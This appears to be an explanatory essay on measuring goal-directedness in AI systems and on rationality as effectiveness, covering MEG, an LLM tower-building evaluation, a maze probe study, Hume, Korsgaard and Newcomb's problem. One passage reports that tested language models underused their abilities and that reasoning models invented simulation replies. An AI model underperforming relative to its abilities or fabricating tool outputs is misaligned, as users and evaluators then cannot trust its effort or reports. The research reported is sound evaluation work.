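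A system that takes the better option only 10% of the time also scores 0.53 bits, because the hypothesis that it avoids that option predicts its behaviour equally well. The paper notes that the measure could instead be defined to make such scores negative.

A predictable system can still score low. Suppose three options have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. A system that always picks the option with utility 4 scores log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A system that always picks the option with utility 3 is just as predictable but scores only 0.12 bits, because no level of competence at pursuing these utilities makes that choice more than 36% likely.

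If we don't know the utility function, we can search a class of functions for the highest score. But if the class includes enough functions of the system's own actions, the score becomes trivial, because every deterministic policy gets the maximum. For example, the system that always picks the 3 scores 1.58 bits relative to a function that values the 3 most. The paper therefore considers only functions of other variables, such as the state of the environment, and treats the score as the evidence that those variables provide.

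That restriction doesn't exclude the stone, since its position is part of the environment. If a modeller gives the stone one option, staying put, it scores log₂ 1 = 0 bits. But if the modeller adds rolling left and rolling right as options, the stone scores 1.58 bits for the goal of staying put, and 95 bits if the modeller counts a new choice every minute for an hour. The formula works properly only when the modeller lists the options that the system really has. A better way to exclude the stone is to ask what it would do if its situation changed.

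MacDermott and his colleagues ran experiments in which an agent had to cross a small, windy grid from one corner to another without stepping on a cliff. They took the optimal policy for a goal of one square, then for goals of two, three and four squares.

| Size of the goal | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
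| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

These scores are in natural logarithms. The second score in the first row can be below the first because the search for a utility function finds only a lower bound. The first score is lower for larger goals because they are easier to reach, so reaching them is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The second score stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that values only those squares predicts it better. With four squares, the score for a function the agent wasn't optimising is nearly double the score for its actual reward. The measure therefore gives higher scores to goals narrower than the true one when the agent's behaviour is narrow.

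### Whether a system uses its abilities

A system can also fail at a goal because it is incapable, and neither the mouse's failures nor a low score separates incapacity from lack of interest. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate them by giving a model a task and asking how fully it uses the abilities it has. Their measure is

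GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀),

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of random actions, and R_c is the best average possible with the model's measured capabilities. A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, even if those are poor.

For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 9 cm high. The best tower is 17 cm, and towers built at random average 15.3 cm. If the model's measuring skill would allow an average of 16.8 cm but it achieves 16.2 cm, its GD is about 0.6.

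The tests used three to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. For an 8 cm block, the standard deviation is 0.8 cm, and averaging nine readings would reduce it to under 0.3 cm. One task was to build the highest two-block tower. Another was to decide how to split blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, the model also had to build those towers, while the simulation replaced its action with a random one 20% of the time and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of these without giving the model the heights.

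To find R_c for the first task, Everitt and colleagues asked each model only to estimate the height of a block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by a builder who makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. They handled the other tasks similarly.

Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025, 30 times each on every task. Most didn't make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1, and their shortfall was small enough that it could be due to chance. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat.

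Everitt and colleagues describe the shortfall as an unwillingness to use a capability, and report that it differs from the general decline in performance on longer texts. But some of the shortfall may still be incapacity, because testing the subtasks one at a time doesn't measure the ability to keep several in view at once. They also left out reasoning models, which often invented the simulation's replies. Much stronger models have since replaced the eight they tested, so the figures are dated, though the method is still useful.

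Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also look inside the model in a follow-up paper, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square in mazes that it could see in full. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. In other mazes with two equally short paths, it picked up a key lying on one of them in 67% of runs. If each run is treated as a single choice between the two paths, the MEG for getting the key is only 0.09 bits, so the key influenced the model's choice, but weakly. The researchers suspect that the model had learnt to associate keys with progress in games.

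Arghal and colleagues also tried to separate the model's goals from its beliefs. They used a probe to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, a rough map of where it took itself and the goal to be. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to this map, which suggests that the model often had the goal but misjudged the maze. Two results weaken this conclusion. At every maze size, the model's moves fitted the real maze better than the reconstructed one, which they attribute to having to pick one location from a blurred map. Altering the activity at a single layer also didn't change what the model did, so they haven't shown that it acts on the information extracted by the probe.

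### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a system fits the formal model someone has chosen for it. They support this with variations on the mouse-and-cheese example.

In one example, there is no cheese for the mouse to find. Every path is then equally good, so Rajcic and Søgaard claim that wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, and that the mouse counts as directed at something it can't affect. MEG handles this case by giving every mouse a score of 0, because all policies have the same expected utility and the most random one is the only prediction available. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the proof of this but reply that 0 is also the highest possible score here,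 which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. The behaviours do score equally, but their score is that of pure chance. However, a mouse searching hard for absent cheese also scores 0, so a low score can reflect a lack of evidence instead of a lack of goals.

In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the answer now depends on what "affecting" the utility means, because the mouse's choice leads to different states with the same utility. The proposition they cite covers only cases with no causal path from choice to utility. But its proof assumes only that all policies have the same expected utility, so the score is 0 however one draws the diagram.

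They suggest that Everitt and colleagues' measure could help with such cases, but it does worse than MEG. When every policy gets the same result, R, R₀ and R_c are all equal, so GD is 0/0, which is undefined.

How finely to specify a goal is a much harder question. A mouse might want cheese, cheddar or this particular piece of cheddar. If cheddar is the only cheese around, "cheese" and "cheddar" assign the same utilities, so they must get the same score. Giving the mouse more options, such as cheddar, mozzarella and an empty corner, helps to tell the two goals apart.

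| What the mouse does | MEG for "any cheese" | MEG for "cheddar" |
|---|---|---|
| Takes cheddar and mozzarella equally often | 0.58 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Always takes cheddar | 0.58 bits | 1.58 bits |

The first mouse seems to like cheese in general, and the second seems to like cheddar in particular. But the second might like both cheeses equally and take the cheddar out of habit, and MEG would still score the narrower goal higher, as it did in the grid world. Observing more choices would distinguish more goals, but any finite set of choices leaves some finer distinction untested.

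Rajcic and Søgaard also ask whether the mouse wants to eat the cheese now or to claim it and eat it later. A theorem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* shows that behaviour may reveal little about this. If a system can influence a later event only through an earlier one, its goal-directedness score is at least as high for some goal about the earlier event as for any goal about the later one. So if a mouse can eat cheese tomorrow only by grabbing it today, it looks at least as directed at grabbing the cheese as at eating it.

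Another example has two mice that each respond to the other's choice. The causal diagram contains a loop, which MEG's diagrams don't allow. If the mice take turns and see only earlier moves, listing the moves in order removes the loop. But the mice may still bluff, so each one's best strategy depends on the other's. One can treat the second mouse as a fixed part of the first one's environment, but the score then gives little information about what the first would do against a different opponent. Working out both strategies together quickly requires too much computation as the number of possible decisions grows.

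They argue that looking inside the system doesn't settle the question either, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers couldn't identify from the weights which task a network had learnt. This is weak evidence that networks don't encode goals, because rearranging a network's internal units can change its list of weights completely without changing what it does, which makes goals hard to detect from raw weights. The maze experiments used internal activity instead and did recover the goal's rough location.

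The examples do show that no measure gives an answer until somebody has chosen the variables, the options and the candidate goals. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their own definition relative. But once those choices are fixed, whether a goal predicts what the system does is a matter of fact, just as a score in bits is once somebody has stated the baseline. Rajcic and Søgaard don't reject the measures altogether, and mainly ask people to make such assumptions explicit.

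Testing a system in new situations can also help identify its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learnt to find cheese by looking for something yellow. As with the agents trained on red doors, it takes an unusual trial, perhaps with a yellow sponge, to show whether the mouse is after cheese or yellow things. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests extending MEG to changed conditions, since a goal that only happens to fit the system's behaviour in the usual conditions should stop predicting it in new ones. Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to run realistic simulations with many agents and watch for features such as persistence, without specifying goals beforehand. However, an observer still has to decide what an agent is persisting in before calling it persistent.

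## Rationality as effectiveness at reaching a goal

A mouse can't tell anyone whether it wants cheese or cheddar, but a person can often state what she wants. We can then take her goal as given and ask how well she pursues it. One proposal is that she is rational to the extent that she is effective at reaching her goals. People who accept something like this have at least five different standards in mind:

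- Actual success: her choice gets her what she wants.
- Expected success by her beliefs: no alternative has a higher expected utility, given what she believes.
- Expected success by the evidence: no alternative has a higher expected utility, given what the evidence supports.
- Reliable success: her choice comes from a way of choosing that usually succeeds.
- Coherence: her ends, her beliefs and the means she intends fit together.

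The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), by Niko Kolodny and John Brunero, distinguishes coherence from what someone has reason to do, which may depend on the facts, the evidence or her beliefs. Reliability plays a large part in Robert Nozick's *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). According to a course *Summary of Chapter 3 of Robert Nozick's The Nature of Rationality*, Nozick treats rationality as an instrument for achieving goals and holds that rational beliefs are reliable and based on reasons.

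### Three test cases

The woman who won $5,000 in the lottery had paid $100 for a ticket worth $5 on average. Suppose she knew the odds and cared only about money. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Suppose the label reads "gin" and nothing about the bottle looks odd, so he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it. Finally, suppose a man wants to pay off his debts and is certain, because of a dream, that a chest of gold lies under the town's football pitch. He hires a digger, finds out when the groundskeeper sleeps and plans the night carefully, but there is no gold.

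| Standard | Lottery winner | Petrol drinker | Treasure hunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | Rational | Irrational | Irrational |
| Expected success by own beliefs | Irrational | Rational | Rational |
| Expected success by the evidence | Irrational | Rational | Irrational |
| Reliable success | Irrational | Rational | Irrational |
| Coherence | Depends on her exact end | Rational | Rational |

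Most people would probably say that the ticket was a bad bet although it won, that the drinker was unlucky rather than irrational, and that the treasure hunter was irrational. Judging rationality by actual success gives the wrong answer for the ticket and the drinker, though it does reflect the drinker's excellent reason not to drink. Derek Parfit (2001) distinguishes reasons, which the facts provide, from rationality, which depends on what a person believes.

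The treasure hunter passes if we judge him by his own beliefs. A defender of that standard can say that he chose well and that the fault lies in his beliefs. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Rationality is Systematized Winning* suggested that maximising expected performance is instrumentally rational only if the expectations are rational too. Adding this requirement brings the standard close to expected success by the evidence.

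But different people have different evidence. In another reader's example, a bet on two dice pays $100 if the total is below 5 and loses $10 if it is above 5. Of the 36 possible rolls, 6 win and 26 lose, so the bet is worth (600 − 260)/36, or $9.44, on average. Someone who has seen a six on one die knows that the bet will lose $10. Similarly, a barman who knows what is in the bottle has evidence that the drinker lacks. It seems fairest to judge the drinker's choice by the drinker's evidence, because he can't act on the barman's.

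The reader used the dice to argue that if people aimed only at high expectations, they could get them by ignoring information. But ignoring information is a bad choice by the bettor's present expectations. Suppose she may look at one die before deciding. If it shows a 1, 2 or 3, the bet is worth $46.67, $28.33 or $10, and she accepts. If it shows anything higher, she declines and gets nothing. Looking first is worth $14.17 on average, compared with $9.44 for betting blind, even though half the time it lowers her expectation to zero.

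In the table, reliability gives the same results as the evidence, but in other cases the results can differ. Suppose a prankster has secretly filled most of the gin bottles in town with petrol. The drinker's evidence is as good as before, but trusting labels in that town is unreliable. Now suppose a woman feels an urge to take her umbrella whenever her knee aches, and her knee usually aches before rain. If she has never noticed the pattern, her habit is reliable but she has no reason to expect rain. Nozick requires reasons as well as reliability, which rules out a belief formed in this way.

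A method's reliability also depends on where people use it. Trusting labels works in nearly every town, seldom works in the prankster's town, and never works with this bottle. How rational the drinker is therefore depends on which of these situations we use to judge the method, much as a score in bits depends on the baseline.

### Systematized winning

In *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*, also from 2009, Yudkowsky defines instrumental rationality as "systematically achieving your values", and sometimes calls it winning. He adds that a person's values cover everything she cares about, including other people, so winning need not leave anyone worse off.

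The word "systematically" excludes the lottery winner. Someone who bought 1,000 such tickets would spend $100,000 and win back $5,000 on average, and she would need 21 winning tickets to come out ahead. So the definition is closest to reliable success. But the same essay describes rational agents as maximising expected utility, which is expected success. The two descriptions are compatible if the agent's probabilities are good and she faces many choices, because her average result will then usually be close to what she expected.

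Yudkowsky doesn't treat maximising expected utility as the final account of rationality. Nobody can do the calculations for most real problems, and puzzles such as Newcomb's problem, in which someone has predicted the choice beforehand, raise doubts about the exact rules. When the mathematics falls short, he goes back to the simpler idea of winning, so he uses winning more as a check on theories of rationality than as a theory of its own.

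Yudkowsky was criticising people who identify being reasonable with following a certain procedure of thought, and who console themselves as their losses pile up that they followed it. He thinks that if supposedly irrational people beat them systematically and predictably, they should reconsider what they call rational. Suppose a gambler claims that her method wins 60% of its even-money bets, and she loses eight out of ten. If her claim were true, she would lose at least eight only about 1.2% of the time, so she should doubt the method. A single loss would not be a reason to doubt it, because she expected to lose four bets in ten.

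Yudkowsky soon worried about the slogan "rationalists should win". Some readers took it to mean that anyone who called himself a rationalist would get whatever he wanted without effort. In a 2023 clarification, quoted by a commenter under the essay, Yudkowsky says that how much people are currently winning is a check on how rational they can claim to have been. This check is sensible for a long run of choices by people with similar starting points, but too strict for a single choice, as the petrol drinker shows.

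Two later posts report similar misunderstandings. *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning* calls the slogan "a bit of a trap" and notes that people tend to shorten "systematized winning" to "winning". *Rationality and Winning* reports that a reader thought its author accepted success in life as an important measure of rationality. By that measure, a careless heir could count as more rational than a careful person born poor.

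Yudkowsky also warns against settling disputes by definition. If someone defines "rational" so that his favourite answer counts as rational, we can still ask why we should care about his definition. Yudkowsky suggests replacing the word with "foozal" to test whether the argument becomes any less convincing.

### What coherence requires

John Broome describes a man who knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only by intending to go through an open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. All his beliefs are true. His mistake is that he intends an end, believes he will achieve it only if he intends a certain means, and doesn't intend that means. Kolodny and Brunero use this combination to define instrumental incoherence.

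Each part of the definition serves a purpose. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth doesn't have to intend the pain, even if she is sure the patient will feel some, because she can pull the tooth without intending to hurt anyone. Someone who intends to go to Alaska doesn't have to intend to fly there if he could also go by sea. A new doctoral student doesn't yet have to intend to hand in the final paperwork, since she can trust herself to form that intention when the time comes.

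This makes coherence a low standard. Ignoring a means that one believes necessary is incoherent, but choosing a poor means when a better one is available is not. Whether the lottery winner is coherent therefore depends on her exact end. If she intends to have $5,000 by Friday and knows of no other way to get it, coherence requires her to buy the ticket or give up the end. If she intends never to take a bet that loses money on average, buying the ticket is incoherent.

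The option of giving up the end is important. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes he can do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If rationality required him to intend the means, it would require him to intend a murder. Broome avoids this by applying the requirement to the ruler's intentions and belief taken together. The ruler must intend the killing, give up his intention to stay in power, or stop believing that he can stay in power only if he intends the killing.

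The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* sets out several objections to this solution. If the ruler can't change his end or his belief, intending the murder is the only way he can comply. Broome's version also treats all three ways of becoming coherent the same, but dropping a belief just to escape the conflict seems less rational than dropping the end.

Coherence therefore isn't a kind of effectiveness. A person who gives up every end at the first difficulty can be perfectly coherent and achieve nothing. The two are still connected, because incoherence guarantees that something will go wrong. The hotel guest intends to live and believes he will live only if he intends to leave by the window, but he doesn't intend to leave that way. If his belief is true, he won't live as he intends. If it isn't, he has a false belief. Coherence removes this guarantee, but it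 doesn't make success likely.

The same kind of conflict can arise among beliefs alone. *Structural Rationality*, by Kiesewetter and Worsnip, gives the example of someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. At least one of these beliefs must be false, but coherence doesn't determine which she should give up.

### When being irrational pays

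In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives a case he calls Schelling's answer to armed robbery, after Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied threats and bargaining. A robber threatens to start shooting a man's children unless the man opens his safe within five minutes. The police are fifteen minutes away. If the man opens the safe, the robber may kill the whole family to get rid of the witnesses. If the man refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that the threat is serious.

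The father swallows a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He staggers about, says that he loves his children and asks the robber to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. The robber also has less reason to fear the father as a witness, and can only flee.

Someone could use the case to argue that rationality isn't effectiveness:

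1. If rationality is effectiveness, then whatever best serves a person's goals is rational.
2. The father wants his children to live, and behaving irrationally for a while best serves that goal.
3. So if rationality is effectiveness, his irrational behaviour is rational.
4. No behaviour is both rational and irrational.
5. So rationality isn't effectiveness.

Parfit himself concludes that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. Taking the drug is rational. If the father thinks his family has an 80% chance of dying if he doesn't take it and 20% if he does, he should clearly take it. What he then does under its influence is irrational, but that is a separate act from taking it. No act is therefore both rational and irrational, and the argument seems to fail.

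But the reply needs a standard by which the later acts are irrational, and most forms of effectiveness don't supply one. Asking the robber to kill the children helps to save them, so it is rational by the standard of actual success. A calm observer who knew about the drug would also expect it to help, so it is rational by the evidence. Reliability gives no clear answer, because such behaviour works well against robbers and badly almost everywhere else. The natural explanation of the irrationality is that the father wants his children to live, believes that the robber might do what he asks, and asks anyway. This explanation appeals to his own beliefs or to coherence. The reply therefore implies that an act can be both effective and irrational, which rules out defining rationality as actual success.

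The reply also requires judging a disposition separately from the acts it leads to. David Gauthier rejected this separation. He thought that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when the person knows the act will be worse for them. He hoped this would show that rational people must act morally. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) tries to refute him.

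A case like the one in Parfit's title shows the difficulty. Suppose a man on a desert island has made himself someone who always carries out his threats, because people give in to such a person. He threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour unless the neighbour hands over some coconuts, but the neighbour unexpectedly refuses. On Gauthier's view, it would be rational for the man to set off the bomb, although he would die for nothing. Parfit holds that it can be rational to acquire a disposition even if the acts it leads to are irrational. He adds that if believing Gauthier's theory were useful, that would be a practical reason to believe it, not evidence that it was true.

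Parfit seems to be right about the bomb, but his view means that someone who always acts rationally may predictably do worse than someone who doesn't. Without the drug, the father would have stayed rational and probably lost his family. This isn't a contradiction, because a theory of rational action doesn't have to recommend always being rational. But it means we can't measure people's rationality just by comparing how well they do.

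A reader of *Rationality is Systematized Winning* suggested a sharper version of the problem, in which someone offers a million dollars to anyone who is irrational. Suppose an act is rational exactly when it wins the money. Then an act that wins is rational and shouldn't have won, while an act that loses is irrational and should have won. The reader compared this to Russell's paradox, about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. The contradiction disappears if the prize-giver judges rationality by a standard that doesn't depend on who gets the prize, such as coherence.

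### Hume, Korsgaard and the choice of ends

All these standards take the person's goals as given. David Hume is usually cited for the view that goals can't be irrational. In his *Treatise* (1739–40), he wrote that preferring the end of the world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason. He thought that we use reason to discover what is true or false, and that a desire can't be false because it doesn't represent the world in any particular way.

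Hume's view is more radical than the claim that rationality concerns only means. Suppose someone intends to drive to Memphis and takes the wrong motorway because he believes it goes there. On Hume's view, only the belief is unreasonable, not the intention. As Kolodny and Brunero point out, this is a poor account of instrumental rationality. The man in the burning hotel is irrational without having any false beliefs, while the driver may have had excellent evidence that the motorway went to Memphis and be perfectly rational.

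The view now called Humean is usually a different theory, on which a person has reason to do whatever best satisfies her strongest intrinsic desires. On this theory, she can still have aims that she shouldn't have, such as intending to smoke a cigarette out of habit when she wants health above everything else. But the theory also implies that a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war ought to start one. A theory based on value can avoid this implication by holding that some ends are not worth achieving, whatever anyone wants.

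Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, argues that "take the means to your ends" can't be the only requirement of practical reason. The rule applies only when a person has adopted something as an end, and wanting it isn't enough. A woman may want a BMW without intending to take the kind of job that would pay for one, and she isn't irrational unless she has made the car her end. But if her ends are simply whatever she pursues at the time, she can never break the rule. Whenever she refuses to take the means, we can say that she has given up the end, just as we could say that the hotel guest preferred singing to living.

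In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard concludes that the instrumental principle, which requires us to take the means to our ends, holds only if something also requires us to have certain ends. She therefore calls it incoherent to accept the instrumental principle alone. Her argument resembles the triviality problem, in which any system looks perfectly effective if its goal is chosen to fit its behaviour.

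But that problem also suggests a way to resist her conclusion. To show that the hotel guest failed, we need to know which end he had, not which end he ought to have had. If he had booked a flight home for the next morning and had always fled fires before, we would have good evidence that he intended to live. Korsgaard's argument refutes the view that a person's ends are whatever that person is pursuing at the moment, but it doesn't seem to prove that any ends are required.

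Korsgaard's own explanation is that willing an end means committing oneself to it, and so making a law for oneself. Wallace (2001) calls this approach "extremely ambitious", because the commitment is supposed to bind a person to the moral law as well as to the necessary means. Critics reply that people sometimes pursue ends in which they see nothing good, and can still be irrational in how they pursue them. Korsgaard also argues that someone who always let timidity or idleness stop her from pursuing her ends would have no will of her own. That may be true, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with giving in to idleness once.

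A further desire couldn't supply the requirement either. Suppose someone who never takes the means to her ends adopts the new end of being instrumentally rational. She won't take the means to that end any more than to the others. A person has to be disposed to take the means to her ends, and merely wanting to do so isn't enough. The argument adapts Lewis Carroll's puzzle about a tortoise who accepts every premise of an argument but refuses to draw the conclusion.

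Raz, in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that a murderer can't give himself a reason to poison someone just by making her death his goal. Raz also considers the idea that a murderer who bungles the poisoning is irrational in the same way as someone who neglects the means to worthy ends. Both points can be true if being effective at reaching a goal differs from having a reason to pursue it. We can assess how well the murderer pursues his goal without accepting that he ought to.

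### True belief as a goal

Some philosophers extend the idea of effectiveness from action to belief. Yudkowsky defines epistemic rationality as systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs, which makes accuracy the goal. *On The Priority Of Epistemic Rationality* (2010) reports that philosophers disagree about the exact goal. Richard Foley (1987) takes it to be having true beliefs and no false ones right now. Others extend the goal over a longer period or add goals such as knowledge and simplicity.

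Foley's goal has to include both having true beliefs and avoiding false ones. Someone who cared only about having true beliefs could believe both answers to each of ten yes-or-no questions, which would guarantee ten true beliefs along with ten false ones. Believing nothing would satisfy someone who cared only about avoiding false beliefs.

The words "right now" matter too. Suppose a scientist's evidence suggests that her project has a one in five chance of success, but she would work harder if she were sure it would succeed. Overconfidence might lead her to many discoveries, so it could be an effective means of having as many true beliefs as possible over her lifetime. Those discoveries don't count towards Foley's goal, because they come later.

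Thomas Kelly objected in 2003 that what a person has reason to believe doesn't depend on her goals in the way this theory implies. According to the course handout *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), he defines epistemic rationality as believing what one's evidence strongly supports and not believing what it makes improbable, with no mention of what the believer wants.

Suppose a woman is about to see a film and doesn't want to know how it ends. A friend who has seen it blurts out that the detective is the murderer. Believing this serves none of her goals and spoils her evening. Yet she now has strong evidence about the ending, so it would be irrational for her to believe that the detective is innocent. If epistemic rationality meant taking effective means to her own goals, she would have no reason to believe her friend.

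One possible reply is that following the evidence is a good habit, which serves her goals over a lifetime even if it spoils some films. This is probably true, but as with Gauthier's view of threats, the fact that a habit is worth having doesn't show that every act or belief it produces is rational. Another reply is that the communities she belongs to have aims that may require accurate information, even when she would prefer not to have it. This explains why others might want her to follow the evidence, but a film-lover alone on a desert island would still have reason to believe what she had read about the ending.

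Kelly's objection is strong if the goal has to be the believer's own. *On The Priority Of Epistemic Rationality* notes that most epistemologists don't say whether it must be. If it needn't be, we can judge beliefs by how well they serve accuracy whether or not the believer cares about it, just as we can judge an insect's eye by how sharply it sees. The woman's belief about the detective then counts as rational. But we could also judge beliefs by how well they serve her comfort, and by that standard the same belief fails. Effectiveness is equally well defined for both goals, so it can't explain why serving accuracy, rather than comfort, makes a belief rational.

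## Whether success is a neutral test of decision theories

If rationality is effectiveness, we should be able to choose between decision theories by letting people follow each one and seeing who does best. Philosophers have tried this most often on Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. A woman faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Yesterday a predictor put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to one-box, and left it empty if he expected her to two-box. He is right 99% of the time, both for people who one-box and for people who two-box. She knows all this and cares only about money.

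Under evidential decision theory, she should one-box, because the theory treats her choice as evidence about what is in the box. If she one-boxes, the million is there with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she two-boxes, the million is there with probability 0.01, so two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

Causal decision theory evaluates her options only by what they can bring about. Nothing she does now can change whether the million is already there. If the probability that it is there is p, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. This is true whatever p is, so she should take both boxes.

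In symbols, let K range over the possible states of the world that she can't affect, and let u(A, K) be the utility of option A in state K. The evidential value V and the causal value U are

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) u(A, K) and U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K).

The formulas differ only in whether the probability of each state depends on the option being considered. This difference matters even if the predictor is barely better than chance, because with these prizes evidential theory recommends one-boxing whenever he is right more than 50.05% of the time.

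### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Of 100 one-boxers, about 99 leave with a million. Of 100 two-boxers, about 99 leave with $1,000. One-boxers like to ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes a careful version of the argument by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, which goes roughly as follows:

1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers do better on average than two-boxers.
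2. Everyone can foresee this.
3. If everyone can foresee that one way of choosing will do better on average, it is rational to choose that way.
4. So one-boxing is rational, and causal decision theory is wrong to forbid it.

The usual reply is that two-boxers had less to choose from, because the predictor rewards people it expects to choose foolishly. Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave this reply in 1978, and James Joyce later defended it. David Lewis says in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

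Ian Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), illustrates the reply with a predictor who leaves the million only for people with blue eyes. Suppose a blue-eyed woman always takes one box and a green-eyed woman always takes both. The blue-eyed woman becomes much richer, although she leaves $1,000 behind every time. Her wealth comes from her eyes, not her choices. Wells thinks the same is true in Newcomb's problem if the predictor scans people's brains for some feature that one-boxers tend to have.

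The example proves that the richer person isn't always the more rational one, but not that Newcomb's problem is such a case. The blue-eyed woman knows the colour of her eyes, so her choice gives her no evidence about the box, and evidential theory also recommends taking both. In Newcomb's problem, the choice does give the chooser evidence about the box, and the dispute is over whether she should act on it.

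Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation about which long run to use when comparing people. With a 99% accurate predictor, there are four averages to consider.

| | Take one box | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes filled as they are for one-boxers (million there 99% of the time) | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Boxes filled as they are for two-boxers (million there 1% of the time) | $10,000 | $11,000 |

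A one-boxer compares the $990,000 she makes with the $11,000 a two-boxer makes. A two-boxer compares figures within a row, because she wants to know what each choice would earn from the same boxes, and taking both earns $1,000 more in either row. The two agree on every figure in the table but disagree about which figures show what would have happened if they had chosen differently. The phrase "does better" in the argument's third premise hides this disagreement.

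Comparing within a row also has a problem. In another of Gallow's games, there are two doors, and $100 lies behind whichever one the predictor expects the player not to choose. The predictor is right 80% of the time. Someone who chooses black makes $20 on average, but would have averaged $80 by choosing white in the same games. The reverse is true for someone who chooses white. If a choice is irrational whenever the alternative would have earned more from the same set of games, both choices are irrational.

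One-boxers who follow evidential theory face a version of their own taunt in Gibbard and Harper's variant, where both boxes are transparent. Evidential and causal theory both recommend taking the $1,000 as well, even to someone who sees the million, because the contents are already known. The predictor foresees this, so followers of either theory usually find the million missing, while people who would leave the $1,000 even when they can see both boxes usually get the million. An evidential theorist can reply that those people had different evidence and so faced a different choice, but two-boxers gave her a similar reply, that they and the one-boxers had not had the same opportunities.

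Lewis thought the argument ended in a standoff. He tried to construct a case in which the predictor rewards choices that are irrational under evidential theory, so that two-boxers could return the taunt. The case is impossible because once the predictor convincingly announces that he leaves a million for people who make a certain choice, that choice has the higher evidential value and is no longer irrational under evidential theory.

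### Functional decision theory and fair problems

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a third theory, and a large part of their case is that its followers end up with more utility. On this theory, an agent should treat their decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would give the best result.

The essay *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* explains the idea with a calculator. If you correctly predict that a calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42, your prediction and its display agree because both depend on addition, although neither caused the other. Similarly, a predictor who works out what the woman's decision method will produce has, in effect, already run it. If the method produced "take both", the box would be empty, so she should one-box.

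Functional theory differs from evidential theory in its advice as well as its justification. Suppose a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, but smoking itself does no harm. Evidential theory seems to imply that a woman who would enjoy smoking shouldn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Its defenders often reply that her craving already gives her this evidence. The lesion doesn't compute her decision, so functional theory, like causal theory, implies that she may as well smoke.

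Parfit's hitchhiker is the case that separates functional theory from both causal and evidential theory. A man is dying in the desert, and a driver will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 when they arrive. Suppose that his life is worth $1,000,000 to him and that she judges people correctly 99% of the time. Once he is in town, paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened, so causal theory advises him to keep his money. Evidential theory gives the same advice, because he already knows he is safe and paying would be no further evidence of it. The driver can usually tell that a man who follows either theory won't pay, so she leaves him behind. Functional theory advises him to pay. People who would pay get 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 on average, while people who would refuse get 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

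The father in Parfit's robbery case had to make himself irrational to save his family, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want to say that the hitchhiker can save himself by being rational.

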